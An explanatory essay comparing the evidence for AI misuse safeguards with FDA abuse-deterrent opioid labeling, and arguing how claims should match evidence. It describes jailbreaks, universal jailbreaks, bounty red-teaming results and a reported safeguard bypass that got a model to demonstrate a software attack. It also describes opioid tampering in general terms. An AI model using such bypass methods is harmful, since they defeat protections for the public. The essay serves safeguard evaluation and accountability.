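# What Evidence Should Back a Claim That an AI Safety Mitigation Reduces Misuse

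## What it means to say that a safeguard reduces misuse

Safeguards are the measures AI developers take to prevent misuse, which means deliberately using a model to cause harm. Developers filter conversations, ban accounts, check who their users are and train models to decline harmful requests. Safeguards are also much of the justification for releasing a powerful model. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic limited its strongest model to a small group of partners until it had safeguards good enough to "reliably prevent misuse". In June it judged that it had them and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

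Makers of opioid painkillers make a claim of the same shape. Some people take these drugs for the high and not for the pain, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls abuse. Manufacturers have responded with abuse-deterrent formulations, versions of a drug whose design makes abuse harder or less rewarding. Side by side, the two claims run: a pill that is hard to crush reduces abuse, and a model that refuses reduces misuse. (The FDA keeps the word "misuse" for something milder, a patient who takes a medicine as treatment but in the wrong way.)

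Each of those sentences combines two kinds of claim. That the pill is hard to crush, or that the model refuses, is a property claim about the product, and anyone who has the product can check it. The statement that abuse or misuse has fallen is an outcome claim. It concerns what people do, how much harm follows, and whether the product's design caused the change. Laboratory tests can establish the property in a few weeks without establishing the outcome.

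### Slow release, barriers and antagonists

An extended-release tablet holds many hours' worth of a drug and releases it slowly. Purdue Pharma designed OxyContin, which went on sale in 1996, to give patients in constant pain twelve hours of relief, so a tablet could contain more of the opioid oxycodone than an ordinary one. Crushing the tablet destroys the slow release, so the body absorbs the whole dose at once, which gives the user a rush and raises the risk of overdose.

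GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, recounts that the FDA expected slow release to deter abuse, and so included wording in OxyContin's original label that the drug had a lower potential for abuse than other oxycodone products. Officials had not recognised that users could get an immediate high by dissolving and injecting the drug, which bypassed the slow release. GAO also thought the label's customary warning against crushing the tablets may have alerted abusers to a way of misusing them. The tablets did release the drug slowly when taken as intended, but the FDA's inference that this would reduce abuse did not hold.

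Later formulations protect the slow release with a physical or chemical barrier. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025) describes a version of OxyContin that is hard to snort or inject because it turns into a "flat pancake" instead of powder when crushed, and into a gel when wet. Such a barrier reduces how much opioid a user can extract, but not to zero. In the tampering tests that *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse* (2012) cites, the new OxyContin released 21% to 48% less opioid than the original, so more than half of the original amount still came out.

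Other pills contain an antagonist, a substance that blocks the opioid's effect. The manufacturer seals it inside the pill, so it has no effect if a patient swallows the pill whole, but crushing the pill releases it. Embeda, which *Advances in Achieving Opioid Analgesia Without Side Effects* lists among the approved products, pairs morphine with the antagonist naltrexone. Barriers make tampering harder and antagonists make it less rewarding, but neither does much about a person who swallows several intact pills. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* counts swallowing among the most common forms of abuse.

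### Refusals, classifiers, bans and identity checks

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer who trains an assistant to follow a constitution, a written set of rules that forbids help with a particular route to large-scale harm. But a request seldom shows what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may want to repair the software or break into it. A model that refuses only plainly malicious requests will help some attackers, while a stricter model will also refuse people who want to make repairs.

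A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that screens the conversation. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe runs two. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks the request and answer together before the user sees anything. When a classifier flags a conversation with Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, which at launch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the trade-off in setting such a filter between missing harmful content and blocking harmless questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology and accepted that this would include a great many harmless questions.

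Account bans act on the user, after the fact. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and 35,000 appeals. But a banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other models that generate video.

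Identity checks make that return harder. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a business registration number. Checks can also widen access, as in OpenAI's programme, which gives verified security workers capabilities that it restricts for everyone else. A check establishes who owns an account, but someone else may be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who worked for about three weeks with a stolen API key, the credential that lets software use a model on somebody's account. OpenAI now requires members with its most permissive cyber access to protect their accounts against this kind of theft.

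### Four links from property to outcome

An outcome claim about any of these measures needs four things to be true:

1. The safeguard has the property: the model does refuse, the classifier does block.
2. The property raises the effort that misuse takes.
3. The effort makes people give up, and not merely switch to another method or product.
4. Total harm falls.

A gang might want a model to write scam messages. The model refuses the first request but complies with a second one a minute later, so the refusal has added hardly any effort. The developer then adds classifiers, and getting through takes a week. That is much more effort, but the gang moves to a rival's model the same evening instead of giving up. Even if every good model were equally well guarded and the gang abandoned AI, it might go back to writing the messages by hand and cheat as many people as before.

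Results from tests of the property can look very good. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful cyberattack requests, each a single message with no follow-up, and the model complied with none, even when the partner tried each of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). But someone who intends harm will not stop at one message, so Anthropic's stated aim is to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

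How hard a safeguard must be to bypass depends on what the user stands to gain. Clymer and colleagues reason that misusing a model stops making sense if getting past its safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save. That comparison has to include the other models the user could turn to. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an attack on one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. But it also means that blocking a task on Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can do the same task with another model. Safeguards have the most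 to offer where a model can do things that no other available model can, and such a lead may be short. OpenAI expects many capable cyber models soon from different providers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of reach of the developer's bans.

Developers' accounts differ on how much AI helps attackers, which affects how much harm a safeguard can prevent. In October 2025, OpenAI saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive abilities. If so, an attacker who loses access to AI would be slower but could still operate. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing lone operators running campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. The two accounts imply different amounts of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without one. If a model provides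 little uplift, even a safeguard that works prevents little harm. Restrictions can also add to total harm. If they slow down the people who patch software, some attacks will succeed that would otherwise have failed.

The FDA met the same difficulties with opioid pills. Its guidance to manufacturers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), warns that a pill that is hard to snort but easy to inject may lead more people to inject it, which carries a greater risk of infection. This is route shift, a move to another way of abusing the same drug. Displacement, a move to a different drug, also followed the reformulation of pills, and natural experiments have since measured it.

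### The FDA's four kinds of study

The same guidance sorts the evidence for an abuse-deterrent pill into four categories. The first three cover evidence gathered before the product goes on sale, and the fourth covers evidence gathered afterward. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| FDA category | Question for the pill | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory manipulation | How much work does it take to defeat the formulation? | Red-teaming: hired or volunteer testers try to defeat the safeguards |
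| 2. Drug levels in the body | How much drug reaches the blood after tampering, and how fast? | Grading how useful the answers are once a tester gets through |
| 3. Volunteers' liking | How much do experienced drug users like the tampered pill? | Uplift trials: volunteers attempt a task with and without the model |
| 4. Postmarket studies | Do abuse, addiction, overdose and death fall after launch? | Developers' reports of misuse, ban counts and incident records |

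In the premarket studies, laboratory staff first look for the tampering method that releases the most drug. Later premarket studies use that method, so volunteers judge the pill when its protection is weakest. Together, these studies measure how well the pill resists tampering and how much effort it takes to defeat it, and they give some indication of whether people will lose interest in misusing it. Only the postmarket studies track what the public does.

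The liking studies have the loosest counterpart in AI testing. A volunteer who rates how much they like a crushed pill, on a scale from 0 to 100, is reporting what drives abuse. People misuse a model to get a result, such as stolen money. An uplift trial measures whether the model helps them get it, but not how many people want it or how long they would keep trying.

In all four categories the FDA wants a comparator, a similar product without the protective design. After launch, the comparator separates the effect of the pill from the effects of new policing, prescription monitoring or a change in the supply of other drugs. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, which makes it a perfect comparator for laboratory tests. It is nearly useless for comparing outcomes, because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusts, and a lower rate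 of misuse there would reflect who the users are.

### Where the comparison is weak

An AI system's safeguards can change after they are tested. Drug testing avoids this problem because the FDA asks for laboratory tests on the exact formulation that the company means to sell, and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and by the end of that month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On August 7 it announced a rewritten biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The next version, Fable 5.1, permits some searching for software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had blocked on Fable 5. These changes tightened some restrictions and loosened others, so a test from early June describes a system that users no longer had by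 autumn. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore asks developers to plan for regular reassessment from the start.

Jailbreaks are also easier to copy than methods of defeating a pill. Word of how to defeat a pill spreads too, as the OxyContin label may have shown, but each user still has to do the work on each tablet. A jailbreak may take its discoverer weeks to find and everyone after that a few seconds to use. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works for nearly any harmful request. Copying weakens any argument that infers the public's effort from a red team's average effort, because the public needs only enough effort to use the easiest copy in circulation. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks includes discoverability, which is how easily a person could get hold of the technique. However, a developer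 can also deliver one repair to every user at once, which no drug company can do with pills already sold.

Whether a reduction can be measured also depends on how often the harm occurs. *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* reports more than 15,000 US deaths associated with prescription opioids in 2015, excluding heroin and illicit fentanyl. With that many deaths, an epidemiologist can hope to detect a 10% fall. Nobody can do the same for biological attacks planned with an AI model, because the count is zero or close to zero both before and after the safeguard is introduced. Comparing counts works far better for fraud and phishing, which happen every day.

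AI developers can see what their users ask, whereas Purdue could not watch what people did with a tablet after it was sold. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for this purpose. Its September 2026 account of misuse covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved these models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers of the first. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred Anthropic's less guarded models, on which it found all the other cases, or Fable 5 may not yet have drawn much misuse, since it was on general release for only about two of those nine months. Anthropic's logs cannot settle this because they cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. A company cannot tell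 from its own records whether a user has given up or moved to another company's model.

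## How the FDA matched the wording of a claim to the evidence

In the United States, a drug's label is the full set of information for prescribers, and the FDA approves its wording. A company that wants to tell doctors that its pill deters abuse needs the agency to agree to the wording of that claim. OxyContin's label has carried two such claims, and there was very little evidence for the first.

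### The label of 1995

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. The label stated that delayed absorption, which the tablets provide, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (how likely people are to abuse it). The statement cited no study and did not specify a comparison product, a method of abuse, or who held this belief.

The origin of the sentence is disputed. Purdue Pharma (2017), answering questions from the American radio programme Marketplace, attributed it to the FDA. The company quoted testimony from Robert Reder, the employee who had discussed the label with the agency, that the FDA added the words on its own initiative. Marketplace had noticed that the sentence was missing from a draft of December 1994 but was in the label by August 1995, after a focus group report in March. Purdue denied that the focus group or its marketing department had any influence. The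 dates fit either account. But Purdue accepts that it had done no clinical study to support the sentence, and that the FDA had not required one. Reder defended the wording as modest: "It's believed to. It doesn't say it definitely does."

The FDA relied partly on the record of an older drug instead of a study, as Jenkins (2002), director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, explained to the Senate in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D*. The older drug was MS Contin, a slow-release morphine that Purdue had sold for many years without significant reports of abuse. The agency also reasoned that slow absorption would give users no immediate rush. Purdue cites research from the time in support, including a 1995 experiment in which a slow-release form of the sedative alprazolam showed less potential for abuse than the ordinary form.

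That research may well have been sound, but it concerned drugs that enter the body slowly, and crushing an OxyContin tablet makes the drug enter quickly. If people prefer a faster effect, that is a reason to expect them to crush a slow-release tablet. The FDA knew that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but according to Jenkins, nobody at the agency foresaw that the practice would become widespread. MS Contin's record was also weak support, because the lack of abuse reports may have meant only that few people had tried to abuse it yet.

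Purdue used the belief to sell OxyContin, promoting the drug as a breakthrough that would control chronic pain better than faster-acting opioids, with less potential for abuse (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*). Reports of widespread abuse reached the FDA from about 2000. In July 2001 the agency and Purdue deleted the sentence, which had stood for more than five years, and added a boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA uses. The new text described the drug's abuse liability as "similar to morphine" (Purdue Pharma, *OXYCONTIN CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert*).

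A 2015 FDA memo describes the 1995 label as having no language on abuse-deterrent properties. That is true only if slow release doesn't count as an abuse-deterrent property, but in 1995 the FDA expected slow release to reduce abuse.

### OxyContin and Opana ER in 2013

The FDA was more careful when it approved the reformulated OxyContin in April 2010. Purdue had shown that the new tablet delivered the drug to patients much as the old one did, and had tested how well it resisted tampering. But the approved label contained nothing specific about deterrence, and the FDA required Purdue to study whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death fell.

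Purdue applied for a deterrence claim in September 2012, and the FDA approved one on April 16, 2013. The new label, which the FDA memo reprints, described the tablet's properties as "expected to make abuse via injection difficult" and "expected to reduce abuse via the intranasal route" (snorting). The wording differs because Purdue had laboratory tests for injection, and "difficult" is close to a description of the tablet. For snorting, Purdue also had a trial in which recreational drug users snorted crushed tablets and rated them, so the FDA let the company predict what users would do. The label also had to state that abuse by injection, snorting, and mouth was still possible.

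By then Purdue had some data from studies of what had happened since the new tablet went on sale. In its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), published two days after the label change, the FDA judged that these studies "suggest, but do not confirm, a reduction in non-oral abuse". It kept them off the label. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible* that the label included only the laboratory and liking studies.

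In the same notice, the FDA blocked generic copies of the old tablet. A generic manufacturer usually gets approval by showing that its product matches one the FDA has already approved, without repeating the clinical trials. It cannot do this if the original manufacturer withdrew that product for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the old tablet for such reasons. The FDA reasoned that the old and new versions relieved pain equally well, but the old one was easier to abuse by some routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

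Purdue Pharma had asked for this result in its *Citizen Petition* (2012), where it maintained both that the old tablet was "safe and effective when taken as directed" and that it had withdrawn the tablet for safety reasons. A lot of money was at stake. Karst (2013) points out in *"Opioid Spring" Blossoms* that the ruling came on the day an OxyContin patent was due to expire.

Endo Pharmaceuticals wanted the same treatment for Opana ER, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone. In 2012 Endo replaced the original tablet with a crush-resistant one, and that August it petitioned the FDA to keep generics of the original off the market. The FDA refused on May 10, 2013, less than a month after the OxyContin ruling. Its formal notice, FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), followed in June and left generic manufacturers free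 to sell copies of the original. The agency also declined Endo's request to describe deterrent properties on the label, according to FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*. Endo could still sell the new tablet, and did so until 2017, when the FDA asked it to stop because the risks outweighed the benefits.

The new Opana ER was harder to crush, as the FDA accepted in a reply quoted in Karst (2013), *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons*. But the agency found that other kinds of tampering still defeated the slow release, and that users could prepare the tablet for snorting with commonly available tools. Some data suggested that the new version was easier to prepare for injection than the old one. Endo's property claim was therefore true, but the agency saw no good reason to expect the new tablet to reduce abuse.

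Endo also had market data, but the FDA called this evidence inconclusive, with significant limitations and less maturity than Purdue's, even though the figures appear stronger than any on OxyContin's label. When the new tablet had been on sale for less than a year, Endo Health Solutions (2012) announced a 59% drop in its abuse rates and a 122% rise for slow-release oxymorphone without the protection. GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics* reports another company figure, an abuse rate 79% below that of the generics.

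Evidence may not have been the only difference between the two cases. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale*, from a society of regulatory professionals, noted that Opana ER already had generic competitors, while OxyContin was under patent until the day the FDA ruled on it. The agency would have had to take several products off the market to grant Endo's petition. The FDA did not cite this as a reason, and the reasons it gave are enough to explain the two outcomes, though a regulator might reasonably want stronger data before taking such a disruptive step.

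### From "expected to" to "demonstrated"

In its April 2015 guidance, the same document that sorts studies into four categories, the FDA explained how the strength of a claim should depend on the kind of evidence. It gave sample wording for an imaginary drug called Tradename.

| Evidence | Sample claim | Sample caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests: the pill resists being crushed and dissolved for injection | Properties "expected to deter intravenous abuse" | People can still abuse it by mouth or nose |
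| Laboratory tests and drug levels in the body: slow release survives tampering | Properties "expected to deter oral, nasal and intravenous abuse" | People can still swallow intact pills to get high |
| Drug levels and liking studies of a pill with an antagonist | Properties "expected to deter abuse via the oral, intranasal, and intravenous routes" | Abuse by these routes is still possible |
| Premarket studies together with postmarket studies | Data "demonstrated a reduction in the abuse of Tradename in the community setting" | Snorting and injecting are still possible, and the design does not deter swallowing intact pills |

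Premarket studies, however good, can support only a prediction that abuse will fall, and the company must add that laboratory and clinical data may not fully predict abuse once the drug is on sale. To claim that abuse has fallen, the company needs evidence from the market. Even then, in the sample text the reduction only "appears to be attributable to the product's formulation".

The claims also name a route of abuse. A company that has tested only injection cannot make claims about snorting. Deterring one route also doesn't always reduce total abuse by much. The FDA gives the example of fast-acting pills that combine an opioid with acetaminophen. People mostly abuse these pills by swallowing them, so making them unpleasant to snort might hardly change overall abuse.

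An AI developer could word its claims the same way. Suppose a red team spends weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon past a classifier and fails. The developer could state that the classifier has properties expected to deter that use of that model, and add that people might still get such help through a stolen account or from another company. The claim "Our safeguards reduce misuse" belongs in the bottom row of the table, which calls for evidence about what people did after release. The FDA has also dealt with an objection AI developers often face, that publishing the test would teach people to beat the product. It lets companies describe laboratory tampering studies in general terms, so that the label does not become "a road map for defeating" the pill, but it wants the design and results of the other premarket studies described in detail.

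FDA (2018), a briefing for outside advisers, listed ten opioids with deterrence language on their labels but credited none with a demonstrated reduction in abuse. Its notes on individual drugs show how finely the agency distinguished between claims. To study injection of crushed Embeda, a pill that combines morphine with an antagonist, researchers gave volunteers the two drugs intravenously. The results suggested deterrence, but the FDA added that postmarket data would be needed to know whether they predicted less injecting.

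The FDA did not grant Arymo ER, a slow-release morphine tablet, a claim about abuse by mouth. Volunteers in the oral study liked it less than the comparison drug, but they were not significantly less willing to take it again. Arymo's manufacturer had good data on snorting, but the first label omitted them because a rival, Morphabond ER, held temporary exclusive rights to that kind of claim. A missing claim therefore does not always mean that evidence was lacking, and a reader could not have learned from Arymo's label why this one was missing.

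In February 2018 the FDA went further than it had with Opana ER, for which it had refused to print a favourable description. The manufacturer of Apadaz, a fast-acting opioid, had hoped to show that the drug deterred abuse, and the FDA used the label to tell doctors that the studies had failed to show this. The agency reasoned that prescribers need to know when a product designed to deter abuse has not been shown to do so.

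### An untested prediction

The weakest part of this scheme is the phrase "expected to". The FDA acknowledged in 2015 that it had limited data connecting premarket results with later abuse. It wanted more research on several subjects, including the quantitative relationship between how much volunteers like a drug and how much people in the community abuse it. Until that relationship is known, nobody can predict how much abuse would fall if a liking score dropped by ten points.

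The guidance was still a reasonable compromise in allowing the prediction, provided that the later studies were completed and the label was changed to match their results. Postmarket data cannot exist before a drug is on the market, and prescribers meanwhile have to choose between pills that differ in how easily people can tamper with them.

### A comparator but no pass mark

The FDA often asks manufacturers to compare an abuse-deterrent opioid with an ordinary version of the same drug. Once the agency has approved a deterrent version, the next manufacturer should test against that one. If the new pill is easier to tamper with than the approved one, it may get no deterrence claim, even if it is much harder to tamper with than an unprotected pill. The standard therefore rises as products improve. For AI, this would mean comparing a new model with the best-guarded similar model, as well as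 with a version of itself that has no safeguards.

An older case shows why studies need a comparator after launch as well. People had been injecting the opioid Talwin mixed with an antihistamine, and in 1982 its manufacturer added an antagonist to the tablet. Arrests and emergency room visits linked to the drug declined, and regulators and researchers concluded that the reformulation had worked. But cheaper heroin was also becoming more widely available in the 1980s, as DiMario and colleagues point out, so it is still unclear how much of the decline came from the new tablet. The FDA now wants postmarket studies to include several comparators, and it wants the company to name the main ones before collecting data. Otherwise a company could compare its drug with ten others and then choose the comparison that made its drug look best.

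The FDA judges the evidence as a whole and refused to say how large a nationwide fall in abuse must be to count as "meaningful". It said the market keeps changing, so a fall that is meaningful at one time may not be meaningful later. Individual studies do have thresholds. In a liking study, for instance, the company must set the required margin in its protocol before the study begins.

Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In* reports that when outside advisers reviewed OxyContin's postmarket studies in 2020, ten years after Purdue began selling the new tablet, they asked the FDA what counts as a meaningful reduction. The FDA could have agreed on a threshold with each company in advance, even without setting a single permanent one. Without such an agreement, the FDA and the company can look at the same 15% fall in abuse and disagree about whether the product has succeeded.

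### What happens after approval

Most of the guidance is advice, but the FDA requires postmarket studies for every opioid with a deterrence claim. It expects several studies that use different data sources and together cover misuse, abuse, addiction, overdose and death. The results should hold for the whole country. At least one study should include people at high risk, such as known drug abusers, but a company should not study only them. Data on a pill's street price can only supplement formal studies.

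The FDA also reserved the power to revise a label if postmarket studies fail to confirm the expected reduction, if people shift to a more dangerous route, or if they learn to defeat the technology. Revision is optional in these cases, and the guidance sets no deadline for the studies and no date on which an unconfirmed claim expires.

Purdue applied for a label claim about real-world abuse of OxyContin and then withdrew the application. Pink Sheet's *Does Purdue's Reformulated OxyContin ER Really Deter Abuse?* reports that Purdue resubmitted it more than four years later and that the FDA had cancelled an earlier meeting of its advisers. When the advisers met in September 2020, they accepted that the new tablet had reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing, but not that it had reduced overall abuse or overdoses. The FDA had not asked them to vote on the label, according to Pink Sheet's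 *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. The FDA promised a final determination after the meeting, but it is unclear whether it issued one.

Other parts of the label have since changed. Knoa Pharma's *OXYCONTIN (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets* (2026), the label under the drug's present manufacturer, includes a warning that postmarketing studies observed addiction, abuse, misuse and overdose in patients on long-term opioids. The Opioid Postmarketing Requirements Consortium's *AADP and DSaRM Advisory Committee Meeting Briefing Document* (2025), which manufacturers had written for an FDA committee by April 2025, describes one such study. It followed patients to see how many came to misuse or abuse prescription opioids or developed an opioid use disorder. Such a study measures the danger of the drug but cannot show how much of that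 danger the tablet's design prevents. The FDA has not changed its approach to deterrence claims, and in 2026 it still listed the 2015 guidance as final.

### What prescribers understood

Careful wording helps only if prescribers understand it. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021) describes a survey included in the FDA's briefing document for the 2020 meeting. The 320 respondents were doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had each prescribed opioids to at least five people in the previous month. Nearly half wrongly thought that abuse-deterrent opioids were proven to reduce abuse by mouth or were less addictive. Only a third knew that these drugs have the same potential for addiction as other opioids.

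The newsletter comes from Public Citizen, a campaigning group that testified against Purdue's claims at the meeting, but the survey was in the FDA's document. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the label, the advertising or something else misled people. The category's name is a likely cause, because "abuse-deterrent" sounds like a statement about real-world abuse, even on a label where every sentence about it begins with "expected to". The FDA had considered "tamper-resistant", which describes only the pill, but rejected it because the term was already used for packaging. Purdue's internal name for its new tablet was OTR, for OxyContin Tamper-Resistant.

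At the 2020 meeting, at least two doctors urged the FDA to drop the phrase "abuse-deterrent" from labels. One suggested that OxyContin's label simply say that the tablet contains materials that make it difficult to powder or dissolve. That wording would describe a property of the tablet instead of predicting its effect on abuse. It would be less helpful to a doctor who wants to know which pill is safer, but nobody is likely to read it as proof that the pill is less addictive. AI developers face the same choice between saying that a classifier "blocks" certain requests and saying that it "prevents" misuse.

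### Purdue's reasons for reformulating

DiMario and colleagues worked from more than 80 of Purdue's internal documents, written between 1996 and 2010 and made public through lawsuits. They conclude that Purdue first took up the idea of an abuse-deterrent OxyContin to protect its sales from generics.

The dates support them. Endo applied to sell a generic OxyContin in September 2000, and Purdue sued the next month. In January 2004 a court held that Purdue's patents were unenforceable. Within weeks McKinsey, a consulting firm working for Purdue, was recommending deep cuts in research but was cautiously optimistic that an "abuse-resistant" OxyContin could reach peak sales of about $2.9 billion a year. But a patent on a new tablet would not stop anyone from copying the old one. In a January 2005 email, a McKinsey consultant wrote that reformulation would not keep generics out unless the FDA required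 abuse resistance in all oxycodone products. Purdue won its appeal in 2006 and slowed the project down. It returned to the idea as the FDA grew stricter, and launched the new tablet in 2010. In Canada it waited until its patents expired in 2012, then lobbied for a law requiring deterrent formulations.

The FDA's April 2013 ruling gave Purdue much of what the consultant had thought necessary. It prevented other companies from copying the old OxyContin, though it did not require every oxycodone product to resist abuse.

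DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is incomplete and that documents of this kind cannot rule out other explanations. The timing also complicates the study's account. Purdue was already working on a version with an antagonist in February 2002, when Jenkins told the Senate about it. That was two years before the company lost in court and at the height of public anger about OxyContin, but it was also after Endo had applied to sell its generic, so both motives could have been at work.

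Even if the commercial account is entirely right, the new tablet is no easier to crush. A laboratory can repeat the crushing test without knowing why Purdue designed the tablet, and if the result holds, so does the property claim. Purdue's motive matters more for the decisions the company controlled, such as when to launch, which studies to run, and when to submit or withdraw an application. The slowdown after 2006 is the clearest example, since people went on crushing the old tablet while the company had less reason to replace it. An AI developer has a similar interest when it cites good safeguards to justify releasing a profitable model. Outsiders should then look hardest at which attacks it chose to test, when it stopped testing, and which results it published.

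However, a sponsor's motive does not reliably show whether its product works. In 2013, Purdue and Endo both stood to gain from keeping generics of their old tablets off the market, and both argued that safety required it. But the FDA had better data on Purdue's OxyContin, and some of its data on Endo's Opana ER suggested that the new tablet was easier to prepare for injection than the old one.

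## Tests by people trying to defeat the safeguard

Laboratory tampering tests and red-teaming both measure effort, and the result depends heavily on who is trying and under what rules.

### Testing a pill until it fails

The FDA wants manufacturers to keep tampering with an opioid pill until its protection fails. They try both simple and sophisticated methods, and record the "degree of effort required to bypass or defeat" the design. If a method extracts 90% of the opioid in ten minutes, they don't need to test what happens after thirty. So that tests of more resistant pills also end, extraction tests run until at least 80% of the opioid has come out or 12 hours have passed.

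Staff run the same tests on an ordinary tablet for comparison. A new tablet that takes twenty minutes to prepare for snorting would be a large improvement if the ordinary one takes one minute, but almost no improvement if it takes nineteen.

The guidance also suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would abuse the drug, and it recommends tests with tools that anyone can get. The agency had good reason to look beyond its own chemists, since its officials had misjudged in 1995 what people would do with OxyContin. The label describes these tests only in general terms.

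### AISI's five steps

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the nearest AI equivalent, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It sets out five steps and comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. In an example from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer then lists its safeguards, including whatever keeps them effective as attacks change. Next, it gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect or check this evidence. The developer then plans regular reassessment.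 Finally, it argues that the evidence and the plan together satisfy the requirement. AISI would like it to publish that argument, redacted if necessary.

The FDA decides whether a manufacturer's results are good enough, whereas AISI's five steps let the developer set its own requirement. The steps also don't include a comparison with a similar model, so a developer could follow all five without showing whether its model is harder to misuse than a competitor's.

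### A bounty that nobody won

In the best-documented test of this kind, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of two classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. They had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

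Anthropic had another model grade each answer by comparing it with the one a version of Claude without safeguards would give. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail.

Of the people invited, 183 made a serious attempt, which meant at least 15 queries and at least three blocks by the classifiers. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The classifiers did let some harmful information through, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

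Sharma and colleagues put the testers' total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, and Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". Part of that effort went into beating the marking scheme instead of the classifiers, so the hours overstate how hard the testers tried to defeat the classifiers. The scores probably also overstate how much dangerous help the testers got, because the most successful reports tended to produce answers that scored well but weren't much use to somebody building a weapon.

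One report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let a little text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is fair when evaluating the classifier, but it should count when evaluating the whole product, because a user can misuse the answer regardless of which component failed.

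The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Blocking jailbreaks is easier for a filter that refuses nearly half of everything than for one that must let harmless chemistry questions through. Anthropic then built a more usable version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. For that version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) relies on an automated test, in which 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place.

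The automated test provides an excellent comparison because it uses the same model with and without the safeguard. Its weakness is that the attempts are fixed in advance, whereas a person whose first attempt fails will change it and try again.

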